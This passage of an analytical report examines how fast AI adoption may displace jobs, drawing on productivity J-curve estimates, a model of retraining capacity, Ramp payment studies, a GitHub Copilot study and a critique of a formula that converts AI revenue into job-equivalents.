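But the same three things would happen if AI saved no time. Evidence that firms are making the unrecorded investments would help distinguish the two cases. In an earlier study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, each dollar of a company's computer equipment was associated with as much as $11.80 of stock-market value, which suggests that investors were also valuing the training and procedures that came with the computers. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about $4.

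Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that it would have taken about $107 billion of hidden AI investment to explain the whole slowdown in US growth by 2017, or between $2.70 and $4.10 for each dollar of recorded AI investment. They considered this plausible for 2017 but doubted that AI explained much of the slowdown in earlier years. Their published paper, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), also corrects for the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software, which raises the estimated level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%, but firms had been buying computers for decades by then.

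### Whether AI will spread as slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect a long delay of this kind. In their view, people and organisations limit how fast a technology spreads, so better models don't automatically bring faster change at work.

Liability is one obstacle to adoption. An insurer that uses AI to draft claim decisions is still liable for every wrongful refusal, so it will probably pay someone to check the drafts until it knows that errors are rare. Laws that reserve a task for licensed professionals can rule out automation altogether.

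Trust takes time to build even where the law allows automation. To be 95% confident that a system makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000, a firm needs about 3,000 checked cases with no such error. A department that handles 20 cases a day would need 150 working days. If the supplier then replaces the model, the department may have to start again, so rapid progress in AI could slow this part of adoption.

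Surveys of AI researchers are weaker evidence for a long adoption delay than they seem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey with median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. They attribute the later date partly to the need for economic deployment. However, both questions were about feasibility rather than adoption by firms, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about whole occupations instead of tasks. The median date for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

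AI may spread faster than electricity did because it costs less to adopt. A factory owner had to put up a building to get the full benefit of electricity, while an office can subscribe to an AI service for a month and run it on the computers it already has. The office has no old plant to write off, and the supplier can improve the product for every customer at once. These differences remove much of the reason David and Wright give for the slow switch to electric power.

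AI agents might also do some of the reorganising. They can write the code that connects a model to a firm's databases, convert old records, and draft the new procedures. In the example above, the firm might then need four people instead of ten for the investment stage, or finish it in months.

Subscriptions and agents don't remove every delay, though. An agent can connect two computer systems in an afternoon, but managers still have to decide who approves its work and what the affected staff will do instead. Low cost also makes it easy for a firm to give everyone a chatbot and keep its old procedures, much as the Taftville mill used a new motor to turn its old shafts.

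New companies could shorten the delay more than older companies' purchases of AI do. A start-up can organise itself around AI from its first day, as some manufacturers did with electricity when they built new plants in the 1920s. If the start-up then takes customers from older competitors, jobs may disappear at firms that never bought AI.

The delay will probably vary widely by kind of work. The argument for fast diffusion is strongest in programming and much weaker in medicine, where errors do more harm. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects changes across the economy to take "years and probably decades", with sudden changes in particular roles during that time. He thinks AI has changed work most in software development, but developers' share of US employment still rose over the past year.

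### The comparison with personal computers

Generative AI has reached individual users quickly. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans and compared its spread with that of earlier technologies, counting from each one's first mass-market product. By August 2024, nearly 40% of adults under 65 had used generative AI (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three.

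AI's lead over the personal computer in speed of adoption is smaller at work than in overall use. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that workers had adopted AI as fast as the personal computer, but the published version (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) concludes that they adopted it faster. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used AI for their job in the previous week, and 10% used it every working day.

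These comparisons count people who use a technology at all, which favours the one that is easier to try. Somebody had to buy a computer for each new user, whereas a worker can open a free chatbot account in a minute. The earlier version also estimated that AI assisted only 1 to 5% of all working hours and saved workers time equal to 1.4% of them. Use has since widened, to 62% of adults by May 2026, but only about a quarter of users use it daily, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

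US businesses adopted the personal computer quickly, but its effect on productivity was slow to appear. David reports that computers' share of the services businesses got from their equipment rose from less than 0.6% in 1979 to 13.8% in 1990, about a 25-fold increase. Yet output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, more slowly than in the previous sixteen years. Growth picked up from about 1997.

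David blames part of this delay on how firms used computers. Personal computers let people produce more reports and better-looking ones, but most firms kept their existing organisation. Some used the new machines as terminals for their old mainframes. If AI follows the same course, its effects on employment could stay small for another decade, even if workers have adopted it faster than they adopted the computer.

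### A model of faster displacement

Suppose, though, that AI does take over work faster than earlier technologies did. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, keeps the eventual amount of automation fixed and asks what changes if it arrives sooner. Adoption follows the same kind of S-curve that Gupta and Kumar use:

*da/dt = κa(1 − a)*

Here *a* is the share of eventual automation that has already happened, and κ (kappa) sets the speed. Adoption starts at 10% and takes 4.39/κ to reach 90%.

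Levy Yeyati assumes that AI eventually automates 35% of all work. The share of the workforce displaced each year is then:

*displacement = 0.35 × κa(1 − a)*

The rate of displacement is 0.35 times the rate at which adoption rises. Total displacement over the whole transition is therefore 0.35 times the total rise in adoption, which is 0.35 × 0.9, or 31.5% of the workforce, regardless of the speed κ. The peak rate of displacement is proportional to κ. It comes when *a* is one half and *a*(1 − *a*) is one quarter, so it equals 0.35 × κ ÷ 4.

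| | Slow path, κ = 0.3 | Fast path, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Total displacement | 31.5% of the workforce | 31.5% of the workforce |
| Peak displacement | 2.6% of the workforce a year | 8.8% of the workforce a year |
| Peak in a workforce of 160 million | 4.2 million people a year | 14 million people a year |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently | 8% | 26% |

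The last row depends on retraining. In the model, a displaced worker needs about ten months on average to retrain and find a new job if there is no queue. But the economy can retrain only a limited number of people a year. Levy Yeyati's main estimate of that limit is 2.6% of the workforce, which equals peak displacement on the slow path. On the fast path, displacement peaks at more than three times that rate. Workers who retrain also enter their new occupations at about the same time, which pushes down wages there. More workers then choose retirement or disability benefits over waiting.

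Multiplying the exit rates by total displacement gives the share of the original workforce that leaves for good, about 2.5% on the slow path and 8.2% on the fast one. In a workforce of 160 million, the difference is about 9 million people, even though AI ends up doing the same amount of work on both paths.

Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains forward, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large those gains must be to make up for the extra losses. At his main capacity estimate, AI has to raise labour productivity by a further 12.0% by the time adoption is complete for the fast path to match the slow one in market output. It needs 7.2% if the calculation also gives some value to the free time of people who stop working. The required gain varies with how many people the economy can retrain:

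| Retraining capacity, share of workforce a year | Gain needed, counting the value of free time | Gain needed, counting market output only |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The required gain falls again in the bottom row because so many people exit permanently even on the slow path that the fast path adds less harm. With a capacity of 1.31%, for example, permanent exit is 24.4% on the slow path and 45.3% on the fast one.

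Levy Yeyati uses two OECD-based scenarios for comparison, in which AI raises productivity by about 4% or 9% over ten years. The 9% gain would justify the fast path at every capacity in the table if free time counts. Neither gain would justify it on market output alone at his main capacity estimate. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates a 15% gain, which would be enough in both cases if all of it were still to come and it already allowed for the cost of the technology. But Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers, far fewer than in this model.

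Employers may adopt AI too quickly from society's point of view because they don't bear the cost that displaced workers impose on others in the retraining queue, so they have no reason to wait for that cost to fall. At the peak of the slow path, one additional displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years.

These results come from a model, and several of its most important numbers are assumptions. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings so that the 8% exit rate would match a rough estimate from a 2024 survey of displaced Americans, and only the rise to 26% is a result. Nobody has measured retraining capacity either. The main US federal training programme for displaced workers trained 37,119 of them in its 2024 programme year, less than 1% of 4.2 million, but most people who lose a job find another without such a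 programme.

The required gain depends most on the eventual share of automation. It falls from 7.2% to 3.8% if that share is 25% instead of 35%, and rises to 9.9% if the share is 45%. Letting retraining capacity grow by 5% a year lowers it only to 6.5%. The model also assumes that waiting never brings workers closer to retirement, which can overstate the earnings lost in a long queue. The model is better evidence that speed can matter by itself than that a quarter of displaced workers would stop working.

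### What faster adoption should change in a forecast

If revenue shows that firms are adopting AI faster than expected, a forecaster should first raise κ, the speed of adoption, and leave total displacement unchanged. Assuming every US firm eventually uses AI, the rise in the Census adoption rate over the past year implies a κ of about 0.5, or a transition of about nine years. The growth in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue from August through October implies a κ of about 0.9, or a transition of about five years.

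Levy Yeyati's κ describes how fast employers hand over work to AI, which neither figure measures. A forecaster could still reasonably use the two figures as a range and give the faster one more weight for programming than for other occupations.

Fast adoption is most worrying if AI can eventually do a large share of all work. In the earlier example of the task-based formula, AI displaced 7.5% of work once every employer had adopted it. In a workforce of 160 million, displacement would then peak at about 0.9 million people a year with κ at 0.3 and 3 million with κ at 1. Even 3 million is below the 4.2 million in Levy Yeyati's slow path.

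The forecaster also needs to allow for the time between buying AI and reorganising around it. If spending reaches its halfway point in 2028 and firms take three years to reorganise, displacement would peak in 2031, however steeply spending rose. If Goldman's finding about recessions holds, a downturn could shift that date. The forecaster should set the delay for each kind of work in advance.

The speed of adoption can change the final result of a net employment forecast as well as the timing. People who leave the labour force during a fast transition may not come back, so forecasters should add a permanent loss when they expect more displaced workers than the economy can absorb. New kinds of work may also take years to appear, and a slower transition gives young people time to train for them and older workers time to retire.

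Faster adoption could also change how much work is eventually automated. Fast sales help AI companies pay for better models, which may take over tasks that current models can't do, but rapid job losses could lead governments to restrict automation. Early purchases can also commit firms to one kind of product. David describes how general-purpose personal computers displaced dedicated word processors in the 1980s and reduced the apparent need for software built around particular tasks. If firms rush to buy agents that replace staff, suppliers may have less reason to develop tools that make staff more productive.

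Higher revenue does not necessarily imply any of these effects. Before raising an estimate of total job displacement, a forecaster should check whether newer models succeed at tasks that earlier ones failed, and whether customers in new occupations keep paying to use the newer models.

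## What payment records show about staffing at firms that buy AI

Payment records can link a firm's spending on AI to its spending on labour. Ramp, a US company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, can see what each customer pays for AI and for many other things, including freelance work. Its researchers have published two studies of AI spending and labour whose results seem to conflict. Firms that relied on freelancers spent less on them as they bought AI, but firms that spent heavily on AI took on more employees.

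### The fall in freelance spending

Freelancers are a sensible place to look for early displacement. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, firms can drop them without severance pay and mostly hire them for separate, well-defined tasks, such as a logo or a blog post. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) compares firms' payments to seven online freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, with their payments to OpenAI and Anthropic from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025.

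The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid a marketplace in spring 2022 paid none three years later.

These totals make the change look more sudden than it was. Spending on freelancers began its lasting decline only around the third quarter of 2024, so much of the earlier fall in freelancers' share of spending probably came from growth in firms' other spending. Stevens also included only firms that had bought freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022. The number of buyers in the sample could therefore only fall from its starting level, and some of those firms would have stopped buying without AI.

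To isolate the effect of AI, Stevens treated the release of ChatGPT as a shock that reached every firm at once but mattered most to those that relied on freelancers. He grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. He then measured how much more each group's spending changed than that of the firms that relied on freelancers least. Dividing one change by the other gives the ratio he was after:

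*AI spending per freelance dollar lost = extra rise in AI share ÷ extra fall in freelance share*

The most exposed firms, which had put at least 75% of their spending into marketplaces, paid AI suppliers $0.03 for each dollar of labour cost replaced. Firms that had put in 50 to 75% paid $0.30. The capture multiplier, which is the labour cost replaced per dollar paid to an AI supplier, is therefore about 33 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. Stevens thinks the true multiplier is somewhere between the two.

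The $0.03 and $0.30 ratios are both imprecise. By the third quarter of 2025, the most exposed firms' freelance share had fallen by an extra 15 percentage points and their AI share had risen by an extra 0.8 points. Dividing those rounded figures gives $0.05, not $0.03, and Stevens describes a 20- to 25-fold saving, which implies $0.04 to $0.05. The $0.30 ratio depends on the final quarter, the only one in which that group's result was statistically significant. Firms that spend three-quarters of their money on freelancers must be rare, because freelance marketplaces took less than 1% of the sample's spending.

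### How much of the fall AI caused

The formula for both ratios divides by the entire extra fall in freelance spending, including any part that AI didn't cause. If AI caused only half of that fall, each dollar spent on AI replaced half as much freelance work as the formula implies, and the correct ratios are twice as large.

| Part of the fall that AI caused | AI spending per freelance dollar replaced, most exposed firms | AI spending per freelance dollar replaced, next group |
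|---|---|---|
| All of it | $0.03 | $0.30 |
| Half | $0.06 | $0.60 |
| A quarter | $0.12 | $1.20 |

In the bottom-right case, AI would cost more than the freelancers it replaced. Any estimate that uses the ratio to convert AI revenue into a number of jobs depends heavily on which value in the range is chosen.

There are good reasons to think AI caused only part of the fall. The most exposed firms spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their decline seems to have started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Stevens acknowledges this, but replies that the later drop was much larger and lasted. He also counts the third quarter of 2022 as part of the period after ChatGPT, though it ended before the release. And sorting firms by one quarter's spending picks out some that were in the middle of an unusually large freelance project, whose spending would probably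 have fallen back anyway.

The ratio also leaves out some costs of switching to AI. Stevens excluded Google, Microsoft and Meta because he couldn't separate their AI products from the rest of their sales, and he couldn't see what firms paid their own engineers to set AI up. Nor does the ratio include the time of employees who take over work from freelancers. For example, a marketing manager who used to pay a freelancer $200 for a blog post might now write it in two hours with a $20 subscription, and the ratio would count only the subscription.

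But AI probably did cause a substantial part of the fall. Stevens cites a study of online freelancing in which demand for writing, translation and similar work fell by 20 to 50%, while demand for work that complements AI, such as building chatbots, held steady or rose. A general decline in freelancing would have reduced demand for both kinds of work.

Most of these firms' AI spending had little to do with freelancers. The freelance share of spending fell by 0.52 percentage points, while the AI share rose by 2.85 points. Even if firms spent $0.30 on AI for each dollar they stopped spending on freelancers, that would account for 0.16 points, or about 5% of the new AI spending. The rest paid for work that employees did, work that nobody had done before, or experiments.

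### More employees at heavy AI buyers

The other Ramp study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), linked the payment records of 21,559 US firms to staffing data from Revelio Labs, which reconstructs workforces from online professional profiles. To screen out one-off experiments by employees, the study counted a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. It then ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months and called the top third heavy spenders.

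| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee per month | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Median headcount growth in the year before adoption (for firms that never adopted, the year to December 2024) | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Headcount after adoption, compared with later adopters | – | No significant change | +10.2% |
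| Entry-level headcount, same comparison | – | No significant change | +12.0% |

Firms that never adopted AI were growing much more slowly to begin with, so Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with firms that adopted later. For example, they compared a heavy spender that started in January 2024 with heavy spenders that started in 2025, using data from the months before the later group started.

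The 10.2% difference is an average over the first 24 months. Headcount was 2% higher after three months, 21% after a year and 32% after 18 months, but few firms had been using AI long enough to make the later figures reliable. In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Kharazian suggests that firms need six to twelve months to learn to use AI well. Under this explanation, a small firm without an engineering or finance department can then do work that used to require one, which brings in revenue and leads to hiring. Kharazian acknowledges that the mechanism remains unresolved.

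The gains are small in absolute terms. At a firm of 27 people, 10.2% is fewer than three employees, and the entry-level gain is about one. Multiplying the number of firms by their average size gives about 44,000 employees at heavy spenders before adoption and about 768,000 at light spenders. Weighting each group's estimate by its employment, including the statistically insignificant 0.6% fall at light spenders, gives an average change across all adopters of almost exactly zero. This average is more useful than the 10% figure for forecasting total employment.

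"Heavy" AI spending in this study is about $400 per employee a year, which is modest by current standards. One group of US executives expected to spend about $2,000 per employee in 2026. The study's data end in February 2026, before most of that year's growth in AI revenue.

### Whether AI caused the hiring

Firms that are about to grow may buy more AI. Heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from comparison firms' in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, while chance alone would produce about 0.5 such months on average. Light spenders showed no such differences before adoption, but they also had no gains afterward.

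Venture capital could explain both the buying and the hiring. Venture investors had backed 34% of adopters but only 9.5% of the firms that never adopted, and Kharazian writes that who funds a firm is a better predictor of AI adoption than its sector. Suppose a start-up raises $10 million in March, buys coding agents in April and hires five engineers by autumn. Comparing it with a start-up that raises money a year later would make the hiring look like an effect of AI, when the investors' money paid for it. Kharazian and colleagues adjusted for sector but not for funding.

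The sums involved make this explanation more likely. An average heavy spender initially paid about $900 a month for AI, or $10,800 a year. Its extra employees would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. AI spending rose later, and junior staff earn less than the average, but the gap is still very large. Read as cause and effect, a dollar of AI spending removes up to $33 of freelance work in one Ramp study and adds about $32 of payroll in the other. It is easier to believe that ambitious firms spend more on AI than that each dollar they spend on it leads to about $30 in new salaries.

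The study's definition of heavy spending could add to the error. If a firm's headcount is unusually low in the month before adoption, or Revelio has missed some of its staff, its AI spending per employee looks high and it is more likely to be classed as a heavy spender. Its recorded headcount will then tend to rise as the firm fills vacancies or employees update their profiles. Online profiles also cover some occupations much better than others, although Revelio reweights its data to correct for this.

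Kharazian and colleagues found a statistically significant gain only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies. Heavy spenders there grew by 13.4%, with no warning signs in the months before adoption, so this is the most credible part of the result. Estimates for other sectors are too imprecise to show much. In finance, for example, the data are consistent with anything from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports a similar split among much larger companies, where AI adoption is associated with larger workforces in technology but only weakly elsewhere.

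Ramp's customers differ from typical US firms. More than half of the adopters were in information, finance or professional services. To enter the sample, a firm needed at least six months of spending $5,000 or more through Ramp. Firms left the data in any month when they spent less than $5,000 or had fewer than five employees, so a start-up that bought AI and then collapsed would disappear from the study instead of counting as job losses.

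### A test based on contract dates

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, deals with most of these problems. It followed 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and reviewing code. These firms had regular contract reviews with GitHub, on dates set before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. Each review brought together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who had to approve new software. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review. The dates seemed unrelated to how fast a firm was growing, so differences in hiring after a review probably come from Copilot.

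Among firms that bought Copilot because of a review, hiring of technical workers fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Departures and total technical headcount didn't change. The drop in hiring amounted to less than 0.2% of an average workforce of about 8,000, so it would barely show in headcount figures for years.

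Raymond and Dillon also ran simpler comparisons on the same firms. After ChatGPT's release, technical headcount at firms that bought Copilot rose by 6.7% relative to firms that never did, while their technical hiring fell by 10.1%. The buyers had hired unusually fast in 2021 and kept those people, so their larger headcount came from a boom that ended before Copilot's launch. Without that history, an analyst could use the headcount figure to report that AI creates jobs or the hiring figure to report that it destroys them.

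That is a serious reason for caution about the Ramp result, but not a refutation. Kharazian and colleagues used a better comparison than this one, and their heavy spenders had 27 employees, not 8,000. Small firms may well respond differently. Raymond and Dillon's data also stop in mid-2025, when Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. The agents that now do longer programming tasks could have larger effects, or run into other limits. Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that agents raised coding productivity at the 718 firms they studied, but people then had to spend longer reviewing the code, so the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment.

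The evidence on junior staff also conflicts. Ramp's heavy spenders increased their entry-level share by 1.15 percentage points, and Kharazian thinks they want recent graduates who use AI well. But researchers at Harvard and the business school INSEAD found that entry-level hiring was 15% lower at start-ups built around AI than at other start-ups (Stan, 2026, *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*). The Copilot result has the strongest design of the three and deserves the most weight for programming jobs at large firms.

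### How both Ramp results can be true

Even if AI did cause the hiring at heavy spenders, that would be compatible with the loss of freelance work. A freelancer who sells through Upwork is not on the client's staff, so a firm can stop using freelancers without changing its headcount. Suppose a design agency with 27 employees pays freelancers $50,000 a year. It stops using them, spends $5,000 on AI, takes on more clients because it can work faster, and hires two people. Freelance spending records would show that AI replaced $50,000 of labour, while headcount records would show that a firm using AI grew by 7%.

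The new employees might also be doing the freelancers' old work, with AI's help. In that case the work has moved into the firm, and adding the freelance losses to a displacement forecast without subtracting the new jobs would overstate job losses. Ramp has the data to check whether the firms that dropped freelancers also hired employees, but neither study includes that check.

The two studies also cover different kinds of firm. Every firm in the freelance study was an established buyer of freelance work before ChatGPT, while the heavy spenders in the headcount study were small, mostly technical and growing fast. A firm's growth can also hide cuts in particular jobs. Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026) describes falling demand for some exposed roles while companies that adopt AI keep growing. Stevens warns that replacement inside firms doesn't show what happens to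 total employment.

### Studies of European firms

French data from before generative AI show a similar pattern to Ramp's. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) compared 232 firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that didn't. Employment and sales at the adopters both rose by about 5% relative to the others. Sales per worker therefore hardly changed, which looks more like expansion than labour saving. Adopters were already much larger, with 108 employees on average against 35, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that something else, such as a rise in demand, could have led the same firms to buy AI and to hire.

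How firms used AI mattered more for staffing than which occupations were exposed to it. Jobs that researchers had classed as replaceable by AI grew at firms that used it in production or computer security, but shrank slightly at firms that used it for administration. If the same holds for generative AI, sales of products that automate administrative work are a stronger sign of displacement than sales of AI in general.

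*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a larger study from the Bank for International Settlements, found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% and left employment unchanged in the short run. The working paper uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Firms that choose AI may differ from those that don't, so the paper estimates each European firm's exposure to AI from the adoption rates of similar US firms.

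Small firms grew most in Ramp's data, but European evidence on them is mixed. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that euro-area firms investing in AI were nearly 2% more likely to hire. Small firms drove this effect, and large firms showed none. Among Danish firms that adopted AI, however, employment fell behind its earlier trend at the small ones. Different choices of comparison firms could explain the conflicting results as easily as differences between the countries.

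### Growth at rivals' expense

All of these studies compare firms with each other, so they can't show whether AI raised or lowered employment in a whole industry. An adopter that becomes cheaper or faster may win customers from competitors, which then need fewer people, an effect economists call business stealing.

Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and make 100 units. One adopts AI, and each of its workers can now make 20% more.

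| | Before AI | After AI, if total sales grow | After AI, if total sales stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter's output | 100 | 132 | 114 |
| Adopter's workers | 100 | 110 | 95 |
| Rival's output | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Rival's workers | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Total workers | 200 | 210 | 181 |

In both cases the adopter ends up with about 10% more workers than its rival, so a study comparing the two would report a 10% gain. But total employment rises by 5% in one case and falls by almost 10% in the other, where even the adopter cuts staff.

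The example doesn't fit Ramp's heavy spenders exactly, because they are too small. A software company with 27 employees may compete with hundreds of others, most of them outside the sample. Its growth would then be real, but the study could not detect any jobs lost at its rivals, because the losses would be spread across so many firms. Comparing early adopters with later ones doesn't help, because those losses would be at firms in neither group.

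Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel are optimistic about AI, but in *Ignore the doomsayers* they argue that the main danger for workers is displacement by workers at other firms that use it. They conclude that a country that slowed adoption would probably lose jobs to foreign competitors. That may be a good reason for one country not to slow adoption, but it doesn't show that total employment across countries would hold up.

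Hiring at other firms, like business stealing, can make a firm-level result misleading. Raymond and Dillon point out that junior programmers whom large firms no longer hire may find technical jobs elsewhere. If they do, the total loss is smaller than the cuts at adopters suggest.

Studies of whole areas avoid some of this difficulty because they count employment at firms that lose customers as well as at firms that win them. Aghion and colleagues list three US studies of earlier kinds of AI. One found that employment grew with AI investment, both at individual firms and across industries. The other two compared local labour markets, and one found roughly no effect and the other a negative effect. Business stealing could produce this pattern, but so could differences in how the studies measured AI. The growth across industries also suggests that adopters did more than take customers from direct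 competitors. A forecaster who sees AI companies' customers hiring should therefore also check employment at those customers' competitors, including any that have bought no AI.

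## Whether AI revenue can be converted into a number of jobs

Studies of individual firms don't give a total for the economy. The most direct attempt to get one from AI revenue came in May 2026 from the blogger amkhal, in *30x in 15 Months*. Customers would not pay so much for AI, amkhal argues, unless it took over work that people used to do. Anyone who knows how much work each dollar replaces can then calculate the number of jobs:

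*jobs displaced = AI revenue × substitution share × capture multiplier ÷ average wage*

The substitution share is the part of AI revenue that pays for work people would otherwise have been paid to do. The capture multiplier applies only to that part. In amkhal's central case, Anthropic and OpenAI have a combined run-rate of $69 billion, 40% of it replaces paid work, each of those dollars replaces $12 of labour, and the average worker earns $100,000:

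*$69 billion × 0.4 × 12 ÷ $100,000 ≈ 3.3 million*

So $27.6 billion of AI spending replaces $331 billion of labour, which is the pay of 3.3 million people.

The result is in job-equivalents (displaced labour cost divided by an average wage), which need not match any dismissals. amkhal finds 2.4 million job-equivalents of these losses in US data, but half of that is pay that failed to rise in jobs people still hold. The result is also a running total, so if the formula gives 3.3 million in May and 7.2 million in October, the total is 7.2 million, not 10.5 million.

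### Revenue

Fortunately, the calculation does not use the growth rate in the title. The figures amkhal gives for Anthropic rise 500-fold in 27 months, from $87 million in January 2024 to $44 billion in late April 2026.

By the end of October, Anthropic's run-rate was $81 billion, as Ehsan reported, and OpenAI's was either $50 billion or $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains why OpenAI's two figures differ. Anthropic counts the whole payment when a customer buys through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method.

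The two companies' combined revenue was $131 billion as they report it, or $151 billion if both count the customer's whole payment. The larger figure suits the formula better, because an employer compares a salary with the full price of the AI. With amkhal's other inputs unchanged, $151 billion gives about 7.2 million job-equivalents and $131 billion gives 6.3 million, so the accounting method alone changes the estimate by almost a million.

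Revenue from two companies leaves out Google and every other seller, and it includes spending by consumers whose use of AI replaces nobody's paid work. A shift from consumers to businesses could also raise displacement without raising total revenue. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's run-rate stayed flat through November, but the company told her that its business run-rate had doubled in the third quarter.

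### The substitution share and Anthropic's usage labels

The 40% comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Software sorts each conversation into one of five types: directive, feedback loop, task iteration, validation and learning. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) classes directive and feedback loop conversations as automated, because Claude completes the task with little or no input from the user. "Translate this document" is directive. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is a feedback loop. The other three types count as augmentation, or assisted use.

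According to amkhal, the automated share on Claude.ai, the product people use directly, was between 41% and 49% across five reports. It was about 75% on the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. By that measure, 40% looks low. But amkhal also describes a rising trend, which the later reports don't support. The Decoder reports that the directive share fell from 39% in August 2025 to 32% in November. Anthropic's March report (2026) found that automation then "decreased sharply" on the API.

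A bigger problem is that the labels describe how a person and Claude divide the work in a conversation, not whether anyone would have paid a person to do it. If someone has Claude translate a letter from their grandmother, the conversation counts as automated, but no translator loses work. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12% were coursework. If 45% of the rest were automated, automated work made up only about 21% of all conversations.

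Assisted use can also replace workers. A designer who works with Claude all day may finish enough work that the employer never hires a second designer. The automated share is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the substitution share.

The formula also requires a share of dollars, but Anthropic counts conversations. A conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that suppliers count to bill for use) as the median conversation, while an explanation uses about a fifth as many. On the API, Claude Code splits one coding job into many small calls, each with its own label, so a hundred automated calls may be one afternoon's work by a programmer who supervised all of it.

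Anthropic has one figure that is closer to the substitution share the formula requires. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought, while 86% reported working faster. But the 27% is a share of people, not of spending, and it excludes employers who cut their own staff. Programmers and managers are also heavily over-represented in the survey. On this evidence, any substitution share from 10% to 75% is defensible.

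### The capture multiplier

The multiplier comes from Stevens's freelance study, which implies values of 33 and 3.3. To convert freelance spending into lost labour income, amkhal lowers both values because platforms keep 10–20% of what clients pay, freelancers have overheads, and some freelancers find other work. The last reason belongs in a forecast of net employment, not of displacement, because AI has displaced the work even if the freelancer finds another client.

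That leaves a range of about 2 to 23, from which amkhal picks 12. The only basis for 12 is that it is about halfway between the two ends. The geometric mean, about 7, is at least as natural a midpoint for a range this wide, and using it would lower the central estimate from 3.3 million to 1.9 million.

Stevens's data leave out infrastructure and engineering costs, which amkhal takes as a sign that the estimate is conservative. But engineers' wages are new spending on labour, so including them would reduce the net loss.

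As support, amkhal cites an Anthropic study of 100,000 conversations in which the median task would have cost $54 in human labour and took 81% less time with AI, which implies a saving of about $44. Controlled experiments found time savings of 14 to 56%, which would be $8 to $30 on a $54 task. These savings are all far larger than the cost of the AI, but they are calculated as if someone would otherwise have paid a person to do the task.

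The multiplier also depends on what AI suppliers charge. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* describes a firm that used to buy a $10,000 personnel service from an outside provider. The firm might now pay an AI provider the same $10,000, or do the work itself with $10 of tokens. The same people lose the work either way, but each dollar spent on AI replaces $1 of earlier spending in the first case and $1,000 in the second.

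At some companies the multiplier may be below 1. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), Bryan Catanzaro of the chip maker Nvidia says that his team's computing costs far more than its employees. But his team researches AI, and much of its computing probably does things that nobody could do by hand, so that spending would have a substitution share near zero, whatever its multiplier.

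### The wage and the range of answers

The $100,000 wage is the best-supported input. Anthropic estimates that US workers who do the tasks people bring to Claude.ai earn an average of $47.90 an hour, which is about $99,600 for a full-time year.

For a cautious estimate, amkhal lowers the wage to $60,000. This raises the estimate instead, because the formula divides by the wage. With the low share and multiplier, $69 billion gives 690,000 job-equivalents at $60,000 and 414,000 at $100,000.

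| Case | Revenue | Substitution share | Capture multiplier | Average wage | Job-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case, May 2026 | $69 billion | 40% | 12 | $100,000 | 3.3 million |
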